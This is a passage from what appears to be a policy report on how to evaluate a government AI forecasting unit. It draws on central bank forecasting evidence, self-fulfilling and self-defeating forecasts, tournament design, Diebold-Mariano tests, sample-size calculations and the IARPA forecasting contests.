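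Let each person's private information have an error variance of 1 and the announcement an error variance of $v$. The weight that people give to the announcement is

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + (1-r)\,v}$$

where $r$, between 0 and 1, measures how much they care about matching others. Someone who cared only about accuracy would have $r = 0$. The table shows what happens when $r$ is 0.75. Without any announcement, the mean squared error of people's decisions would be 1.

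| Error variance of the announcement | Weight it deserves | Weight people give it | Mean squared error of their decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 1.33 |

An announcement as accurate as people's own information helps them, even though they rely on it too much. If its error variance is four times that of their own information, it makes their decisions worse than no announcement would.

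Lars Svensson, who later became a deputy governor of Sweden's central bank, replied in 2006 that the model is an argument for openness. However much people want to match each other, making the announcement more accurate can do harm only if its error variance is more than eight times that of an individual's private information. If the announcement is at least as accurate as that information, publishing it is always better than saying nothing. Svensson thought central banks would easily be accurate enough on both counts. The record supports him, because even in their weaker years the Federal Reserve's staff have roughly matched the average of about fifty firms, which is a harder test than the model's comparison with one person's information.

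An AI unit would probably know more about AI than a pension fund manager does. It might know much less than a developer does about the developer's next model, but the developer would have no reason to defer to it. The people most at risk of deferring too much are those in between, such as analysts and expert panellists, who have useful knowledge but might move their forecasts towards the official one because being wrong is safer when others are wrong too. If panellists did this, their errors would resemble the unit's, and the government would lose an independent check on its own forecasters.

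### Whether central bank announcements move private forecasts

In *Do Central Bank Forecasts Influence Private Agents?* (2015), Hubert found that the inflation forecasts published by the central banks of Britain, Canada, Japan, Sweden and Switzerland all influenced private forecasts. Accuracy did not explain the influence, since only Sweden's forecasts were more accurate than private ones. Private forecasters may have read the central banks' forecasts as signals of what the banks intended to do.

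Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson found something similar in the United States in *High-Frequency Identification of Monetary Non-Neutrality* (2018). They measured how much each Federal Reserve announcement surprised traders by how far interest-rate futures moved in the half hour around it. After an unexpected rise in rates, the Blue Chip forecasters tended to raise their growth forecasts, although a rise should make them expect slower growth. Nakamura and Steinsson concluded that the forecasters had taken the decision as a sign that the Federal Reserve knew the economy was stronger than they had thought.

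Michael Bauer and Eric Swanson offered a simpler explanation in *An Alternative Explanation for the "Fed Information Effect"* (2023). Good economic news often comes out in the weeks before a meeting. It leads the Federal Reserve to raise rates by more than traders expect and forecasters to raise their growth forecasts, so surprise rate rises and higher growth forecasts occur together even if forecasters learn nothing from the decision. When Bauer and Swanson controlled for the earlier news, most of the effect disappeared. They also asked the Blue Chip forecasters, and few said they would raise their growth forecasts after a surprise rate rise. The same objection could apply to part of Hubert's result, because central banks and private forecasters read the same statistics.

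There is firmer evidence that a central bank's forecasts of its own actions have an effect. Coroneo cites two studies that found that market uncertainty about future interest rates fell after the Federal Reserve began publishing its officials' rate projections in 2012. People seem to listen most closely when an institution forecasts something it controls. If so, an AI unit's forecast of benchmark scores might have little influence, while its forecast of when dangerous systems will arrive could have a lot, because companies would read it as a clue to the timing of new rules. A developer that expected restrictions on release in 2028 might hurry to release its models in 2027.

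### Investment and racing

Suppose that spending on data centres would grow by 30 percent next year if the government published no forecast, and that each percentage point in an official forecast adds 0.2 points to growth, because a higher forecast reassures lenders. If a unit publishes the honest figure of 30 percent, growth will be 36 percent, and the forecast will be wrong by six points. If a careless unit publishes 40 percent, growth will be 38 percent, and the forecast will be wrong by only two points. Evaluators who ignored the effect of forecasts on growth would prefer the careless unit.

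Only a forecast of 37.5 percent, which allows for its own effect, would come exactly true. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that such a forecast exists under fairly general conditions. In practice a unit would have to estimate the 0.2, which nobody has measured for AI. It would also have to accept that its forecast had raised growth by a quarter. If AI investment turned out to be excessive, investors could fairly blame the government for encouraging it.

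The effect could be worse in a race between developers or countries. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can go faster by taking less care over safety. In the model, the danger grows as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities. An official forecast that a Chinese laboratory will catch up with the Americans within a year would give both sides that kind of information. American companies might cut back on testing to stay ahead, and the laboratory would learn that it was closer than it had thought.

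The effect could also go the other way. A credible forecast that a rival was two years behind would weaken the argument for haste, so people with a stake in the policy would have reason to contest the forecast.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A warning reverses the arithmetic of the investment example because people who believe it try to prevent what it forecasts. Suppose AI-assisted criminals would break into 100 hospitals next year without a warning, and each break-in the unit forecasts leads hospitals to prevent 0.6 break-ins. If the unit forecasts 100, only 40 happen and the forecast looks badly wrong. If it forecasts 62.5, then 62.5 happen and the forecast looks perfect. A unit paid for accuracy would therefore publish the lower forecast, even though it leads to 22.5 more break-ins.

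The unit can do what central banks do for interest rates and state the condition behind its forecast. It can forecast 100 break-ins "if hospitals keep patching at this year's pace", publish that pace, and say separately how many it expects after hospitals have responded. If hospitals then patched faster and only 40 break-ins happened, the forecast of 100 would not count as an error. But a poor forecaster could avoid being judged by setting conditions so demanding that they are never met. The condition therefore has to be something that outsiders can measure, and the unit has to name it before the outcome is known.

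People can overlook a forecast's conditions even when they are clearly stated. Bernanke points out that the public and the press often ignore the Bank's assumptions, which can reduce public confidence in it or spread needless gloom. The Bank had stated its assumption about energy bills in August 2022, but its forecast of 13 percent inflation is easier to remember than the reason the forecast was too high.

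It is also hard to tell whether a warning prevented harm or exaggerated the danger. Before 2000, engineers warned that many computers would fail because they stored years as two digits. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. The repairs may have worked, but some countries that had spent much less, including Italy and South Korea, also had few problems, which suggests that some of the money was wasted. That isn't conclusive, because those countries also used software that others had repaired. For AI, the most useful evidence would come from comparing similar organisations, only some of which acted on a warning. If hospitals that patched their software and hospitals that didn't had equally few computer break-ins, the danger was probably exaggerated.

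### Delay and secrecy

Delaying a forecast's publication avoids most of these effects. Federal Reserve staff can write that a recession is likely without alarming the public, because their forecasts are released only about five years later.

A five-year delay in publishing forecasts is too long for AI. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about 100,000-fold in five years, and a unit with bad methods could use them throughout that growth before outsiders could see the problem. A delay of six months or a year would be long enough to remove most of the risk that a forecast about which laboratory is ahead starts a race. The same delay would make a warning useless, because hospitals need it before criminals attack them.

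A classified annex, like the one the America First Policy Institute proposes, lets a unit use intelligence and company secrets while still publishing part of its forecast. But the annex may stay secret indefinitely. If it contains the dates and probabilities, and the public part predicts only "continued rapid progress", nobody outside government will be able to check how accurate the forecasts were.

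| Arrangement | Who can act on the forecast at once | Can it move markets or rivals? | When outsiders can score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate publication | Everyone | Yes | When the outcome is known |
| Release after a fixed delay | Officials | Only if it leaks | After the delay |
| Public summary with classified annex | Everyone for the summary, cleared officials for the annex | Yes, through the summary | The annex perhaps never |

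Secrecy can also let an error spread. The exaggerated estimates of Soviet missiles in the late 1950s were classified, but parts leaked, and the "missile gap" became an issue in the 1960 presidential election. President Eisenhower had evidence from spy planes that cast doubt on the gap but would not reveal it, so the public heard the alarming forecast without the evidence against it. A unit with a classified annex should therefore have a quick way to publish a correction when an alarming number leaks. It should also set a date on which each annex becomes public unless an official gives a written reason to withhold it.

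## How to test whether a government unit adds anything

To judge whether a unit told officials anything new, evaluators need to know what outside forecasters were predicting on the same day. Releasing the unit's old forecasts would only let outsiders find its mistakes. Economists who studied the Federal Reserve had to match its Greenbook forecasts with private surveys that came out on other dates. An AI forecasting unit could collect better evidence by recording outside forecasts on the same day as its own, starting in its first month.

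Governments often don't collect the data needed for this test. In *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, Friedman and Zeckhauser write that US intelligence agencies do not systematically score their own estimates, and that many people defend this by saying that scoring would be impossible or unwise. Friedman and Zeckhauser think both objections are mostly unfounded.

### A head-to-head test

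The test would have five steps:

1. Officials, the unit and outside forecasters propose questions. A neutral body chooses about 100 of them each quarter and writes down how it will settle each one.
2. The unit and the outsiders give a probability for every question on the same day, without seeing each other's answers.
3. The neutral body seals the answers and combines the outsiders' probabilities by a rule it has already announced, such as taking the median.
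4. When a question's date arrives, the neutral body decides what happened without looking at the forecasts.
5. An analyst compares the scores, and checks whether the unit's forecasts would have improved the outsiders' average.

People who can see the scores during a contest have a reason to stop giving honest answers. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) recalls leading his university department's football forecasting contest with a few games to go. He switched to more cautious probabilities, nearly the same as the bookmakers', and later found that his closest rival had been using the bookmakers' odds all along. Contestants in second or third place are instead tempted to exaggerate and hope for luck. MacKay recommends collecting all forecasts in advance and making any reward proportional to the score. A legislature that renewed a unit's budget only if the unit beat the outsiders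 would encourage the same tactics.

The neutral body also has to decide in advance how to combine the outsiders' forecasts, because the top score among many forecasters is often due to luck. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated contests of about 100 questions and found that the winner was less likely than one would expect to be among the most skilled contestants. Comparing the unit with whichever outsider did best that year would therefore be unfair to the unit.

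A unit that uses secret information could still take part. It could publish a digital fingerprint of its forecast file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file, and release the file when the secrecy ends. The file should include some random text so that nobody can recover a forecast by trying every percentage from 0 to 100.

### Testing which side was more accurate

Diebold and Mariano's test of equal accuracy starts with the gap between the two sides' scores on each question. If $p_i$ is the outsiders' probability, $q_i$ is the unit's and $o_i$ is 1 or 0 for what happened, then

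$$d_i = (p_i - o_i)^2 - (q_i - o_i)^2, \qquad \text{DM} = \frac{\bar d}{\text{standard error of } \bar d}$$

where $\bar d$ is the average gap. If the outsiders said 40 percent, the unit said 70 and the event happened, the gap is 0.36 − 0.09 = 0.27 in the unit's favour. When two forecasters are equally accurate, the statistic falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5 percent of the time, so a result outside that range is evidence of a real difference.

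The usual formula for the standard error assumes that the gaps are independent. Neighbouring gaps are correlated when forecasts overlap, so Diebold and Mariano allow for that correlation.

Bank of England staff run this test as part of the method they published in *Learning from forecast errors*, with a correction for short records. For 35 forecasts made eight quarters ahead, the correction shrinks the test statistic by about a fifth. Coroneo also warns that standard tests can mislead on short records, and recommends versions designed for small samples.

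The Bank compares its forecasts with those of four mechanical models. Staff re-estimate each model using only the data available at the time, then divide its root mean squared error by the Bank's. For inflation a year ahead, a forecast of no change had errors 1.37 times the Bank's. Two years ahead, the Bank's main economic model, run without human judgement, had errors 9 percent smaller than the Bank's. This comparison favours the model, because staff improved its treatment of energy after the 2022 price shock.

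The staff then test for bias and efficiency. They also decide in advance which release of the official statistics counts as the outcome, normally the one published three years after the first. An AI evaluator would likewise have to specify the version of each benchmark, since test-makers change their tasks.

Diebold and Mariano's test can miss a real lead that changes in size over time. The moving-window check that the Bank's staff use for bias also works for relative accuracy, and would show if an AI unit's lead faded, as the Federal Reserve's did. The staff have released their statistical code as a free Python package. The bias and efficiency tests suit quantities, such as revenue or task length, better than yes-or-no events, but the accuracy test works with any score.

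### How many questions it takes

Suppose the unit's average Brier score is truly 0.02 better than the outsiders'. That is the gap if the outsiders' probabilities typically differ from the true chance by 20 percentage points and the unit's by 14, since $0.20^2 - 0.14^2 \approx 0.02$. If the gap also varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the average gap after $n$ independent questions is $0.2/\sqrt{n}$.

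A result is significant at the 5 percent level if the measured gap is at least 1.96 standard errors. For the test to have an 80 percent chance of finding this, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. The number of questions needed is therefore

$$n = \left(\frac{2.8 \times 0.2}{0.02}\right)^2 = 784$$

A unit that answered eight questions a year, one for each meeting of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, would need 98 years. At 100 questions a quarter, it would need about two. After one year, with 400 questions answered, the test would have only about an even chance of detecting the unit's lead.

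The table shows how the number changes with the assumptions.

| True gap in Brier score | Standard deviation 0.1 | Standard deviation 0.2 | Standard deviation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 784 | 3,136 | 7,056 |
| 0.02 | 196 | 784 | 1,764 |
| 0.04 | 49 | 196 | 441 |

The standard deviation depends mostly on how far apart the two sides' forecasts are. If an event's true chance is $\pi$, luck makes the gap vary by

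$$2\,|p - q|\,\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}$$

which is never more than the difference between the two probabilities. A standard deviation of 0.2 therefore suits forecasters who typically disagree by about 20 points on evenly balanced questions.

The worse forecaster often wins a contest with few questions. If one forecaster typically misses the true chance by 15 percentage points and a rival misses by 20, the better one wins a 100-question contest only about three times in four, according to *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023).

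### Related questions count for fewer

If a new training method makes every model better at mathematics, programming and hacking in the same month, a forecaster who missed it will be wrong on all the related questions at once. When $n$ questions fall into groups of $m$, and the score gaps within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, they are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent questions. Suppose that the 100 questions in a quarter cover ten topics with ten questions each, and that the correlation within a topic is 0.2. They are then worth about 36 independent questions, and the two-year test takes five and a half years. Writing more questions on the same ten topics could never raise the figure above 50, so the neutral body should look for more topics.

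Questions asked in different quarters can be related. If 100 questions asked in March and 100 asked in June all depend on whether the same model comes out by December, the June questions add little new evidence about the unit's skill.

### Whether the unit improves the outsiders' average

As with inflation forecasts, a less accurate unit can still improve the outsiders' average. When someone takes a plain average of two sets of probabilities, its Brier score is

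$$B_{\text{average}} = \frac{B_{\text{unit}} + B_{\text{outsiders}}}{2} - \frac{D^2}{4}$$

where $D^2$ is the average squared difference between the two sides' probabilities. If the outsiders score 0.16, the unit scores 0.17 and they typically differ by 20 points, the average scores 0.155, which is better than either.

However, another outside panel might improve the average just as much. The analyst should repeat the calculation with a different outside group in the unit's place, such as a team of AI bots, which would cost far less than a government office.

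Romer and Romer's regression also works for probabilities. With the scores in this example, the standard error of $b$, the weight on the unit's forecast, is about $2/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ independent questions. Distinguishing the weight from zero with 80 percent power takes about 125 questions if the best weight is 0.5 and 784 if it is 0.2. A unit could therefore show that it adds something well before anyone could tell whether it was the more accurate forecaster.

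The regression requires more questions when the unit's probabilities are close to the outsiders'. If they typically differed by only 5 percentage points, detecting a weight of 0.5 would take about 2,000 questions.

### What the intelligence agencies' contests showed

IARPA's Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) forecasting tournament ran from 2011 to 2015. Five research teams forecast events such as elections, wars and currency movements. According to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021), each team ran its own platform, but all five answered the same questions, with horizons from a few weeks to several months. The tournament included about 500 questions in four years, according to *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision*.

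IARPA aimed to improve on a control group's forecasts by 50 percent. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, improved on them by more than 70 percent, according to *ACE forecasting*, a US government case study. A test with 500 independent questions and the standard deviation assumed above can reliably detect a gap of 0.025, so it would very likely have detected a lead this large. The Good Judgment Project trained its forecasters, put them in groups and gave more weight to those with good records.

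ACE's scoring had a flaw that an AI test should avoid. Forecasters could update their answers daily, and their score on a question was the average over the days it stayed open. A question such as "Will this happen by June?" closes early if the event happens, so the early forecasts count for more when the answer is yes. Suppose a question lasts two days and the event has a 10 percent chance of happening on each day. The true chance at the start is 20 percent, but a forecaster gets the best expected score by answering 27 percent. Collecting a single sealed forecast per question removes the problem.

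The agencies also ran a prediction market on their classified network. It opened in 2010, used points instead of money, and received about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people before its funding ended in 2020 (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022, *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*).

Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared this market with the agencies' ordinary work. They turned 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports into questions for the market. The reports used phrases such as "moderate confidence" instead of numbers, so five experienced analysts estimated the probability that each report implied. On average, the market's probabilities missed the outcome by 0.302, and the probabilities inferred from the reports missed it by 0.416.

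The comparison has two weaknesses. The market's questions opened between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out, so its traders had newer information. Stastny and Lehner found that the market's lead was smaller after longer delays, which suggests that newer information was not the main cause of the lead. The more serious weakness is that the readers often disagreed about what the reports meant. Their estimates differed by 50 points or more on 22 of the 83 questions that at least two of them answered.

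Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, argued that the readers had mixed their own opinions into their estimates. He noted that their personal forecasts, made before they read the reports, were about as accurate as the market's, with Brier scores of 0.194 and 0.188. Lehner and Stastny (2019), in *A response to Mandel’s (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, replied that two forecasts of the same events will naturally be similar, and calculated that personal opinion explained only about 12 percent of the variation in the readers' estimates. They had also meant to score the reports as readers understood them.

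Both sides have a point, but the dispute would not have arisen if the reports had given probabilities. Perry World House (2022), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, recommends that a government forecasting platform use explicit percentages and combine people's stated probabilities instead of running a prediction market.

Mandel's figures imply that the gap between the market's score and a reader's estimate had a standard deviation of about 0.31. With that much variation, detecting a true gap of 0.02 would take about 1,900 independent questions, or nearly five years at 100 a quarter. Forecasts that average many people's opinions should vary less than one reader's estimates, so an AI test would probably need fewer questions.

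### The dispute over classified information

The best-known claim from these contests is that amateurs beat professional analysts with access to classified information. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a statement that the project outperformed the classified prediction market "by 25 or 30 percent". If secret information helped forecasters so little, a government AI unit with secret test results might have little to add.

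The comparison doesn't show that. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) explains that it compared the project's best method of combining public forecasts with an ordinary prediction market used by the analysts. Researchers picked that method after seeing the results, though several others did about as well. When the public forecasters also used a market, they were about as accurate as the analysts, and a plain average of their forecasts was notably worse. Much of the 30 percent therefore seems to have come from better methods of combining forecasts. The question is hard to settle because much of the underlying data is still classified.

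The analysts' market may not have measured expertise well either. Its traders chose which questions to answer, and outsiders don't know how often they forecast outside their own field (for example, an expert on East Africa forecasting the price of the rouble).

To measure how much secret information improves forecasts, a test using bots should change only the information, as with the two sets of bots suggested earlier. If the unit uses human forecasters, it could show the secret results to a randomly chosen half of them, then combine each half's forecasts separately, using the same method.

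### AI questions that settle within a year

Asking 100 questions a quarter for two years would require 800 AI questions that resolve quickly. Many such questions exist, but each kind has a different weakness.

| Question | Who could supply the answer | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score on a named benchmark by a given date | The benchmark's operator | The best models reach the maximum score |
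| Longest software task public models can complete | METR | METR changes its tasks |
| How far Chinese models trail American ones | An independent tester | The unit itself runs the tests |
| Combined revenue of leading AI companies | Company accounts | Companies count revenue differently |
| Share of working hours in which people use AI | A statistical agency | The survey's definition of AI changes |
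| Whether a company raises its own danger rating | The company's safety documents | The company drops the category |
| How quickly hospitals fix a serious software flaw | A cybersecurity agency | Few hospitals report |

The neutral body should write a fallback for each case in advance, such as a second data source or a date on which it will cancel the question. Officials should choose a large share of the questions, so that questions about benchmark scores, which are easy to settle, do not crowd out the rest.

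The unit may know the answers to some questions from testing models before release. The analyst should score those questions separately, because they show the value of access but are weak evidence of the unit's forecasting skill.

Forecasts for 2035 are harder to evaluate. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) asked experts what researchers in the field should work on, and evaluating forecasts that have only partly come due was among the highest priorities. One approach is to ask a unit to forecast the intermediate steps too. A unit that expects AI to do most AI research by 2032 should be able to say what share it will do next year. Accuracy on the early steps is only modest evidence of accuracy on the later ones, as the 2022 tournament found no relationship between forecasters' accuracy and their views on catastrophe by 2100.

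### When accuracy cannot be scored

Scores are a poor way to tell who forecasts rare disasters better. Suppose some kind of AI-assisted attack has a true chance of 3 percent a year, and the unit forecasts 3 percent while outsiders forecast 1 percent. The outsiders have understated the danger by a factor of three, but the expected gap in Brier scores is only 0.0004. Detecting that gap would take about 2,300 independent cases, and each year might supply only one. The logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, would still need about 1,650.

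MacKay describes a score designed for forecasters of events such as earthquakes. A forecaster who says that the chance is $q$ receives

$$1 - q + X\ln q$$

where $X$ is 1 if the earthquake happens and 0 if it does not. Raising the forecast from one in a million to one in ten costs a tenth of the normal payment in a quiet year, but reduces the penalty after an earthquake from about 13.8 to 2.3. This gives forecasters a reason to be honest. It doesn't help anyone to identify the better forecaster in a quiet decade, when whoever gave the lowest number will have the best score.

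Evaluators can score forecasts of smaller events that tend to come before a disaster, such as failed attacks or flaws that AI finds in power station software. These events are more common than disasters, but a unit that predicts them well might still misjudge how often they lead to one.

Evaluators can also measure how early a forecast came. *Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts in Prediction Tournaments* defines a good forecast as one that is accurate and made earlier than other good forecasts. If the unit's probability for a new capability passed 50 percent in March, the outsiders' passed it in June and the capability arrived in September, the unit gave officials three extra months of warning. A unit could also gain lead time by always guessing high, so evaluators should count its false alarms and compare lead times only at thresholds where both sides raise false alarms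 equally often.

Evaluators can also judge forecasters' reasoning before the outcome is known. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) describes a method that rates forecasters' written explanations on 60 criteria, combines the ratings into one score and checks that score against the forecasters' accuracy. Forecasters who knew what earned high ratings might learn to write better explanations without forecasting any better, so relying on this method alone would be a mistake.

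Accurate forecasts can also go unused. One person Samotin and colleagues interviewed estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had ever cited the classified market. The researchers asked 25 national security professionals why the agencies had not made more use of crowd forecasts. Sixty percent pointed to bureaucratic politics, 56 percent to officials' lack of interest in probabilities, and 48 percent to ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were. Only 8 percent cited difficulty of use. The researchers had chosen people who already knew about the projects, so other officials might give different reasons.

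A unit could measure its influence by asking officials to write down a probability and a planned decision before and after reading its report. Stastny and Lehner's readers recorded probabilities this way, but not planned decisions. They changed their forecasts in the direction opposite to the report's conclusion 37 times, and 32 of those changes made the forecasts more accurate. The reports' analysis therefore seems to have helped some readers even when the conclusions were wrong, although the readers' forecasts did not improve significantly overall.

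Recording decisions would also show when a better forecast makes no difference. If an agency would order hospitals to patch their software at any probability above 20 percent, a forecast that moves its estimate from 60 to 80 percent does not change its decision, while one that moves it from 15 to 30 percent leads to an order.
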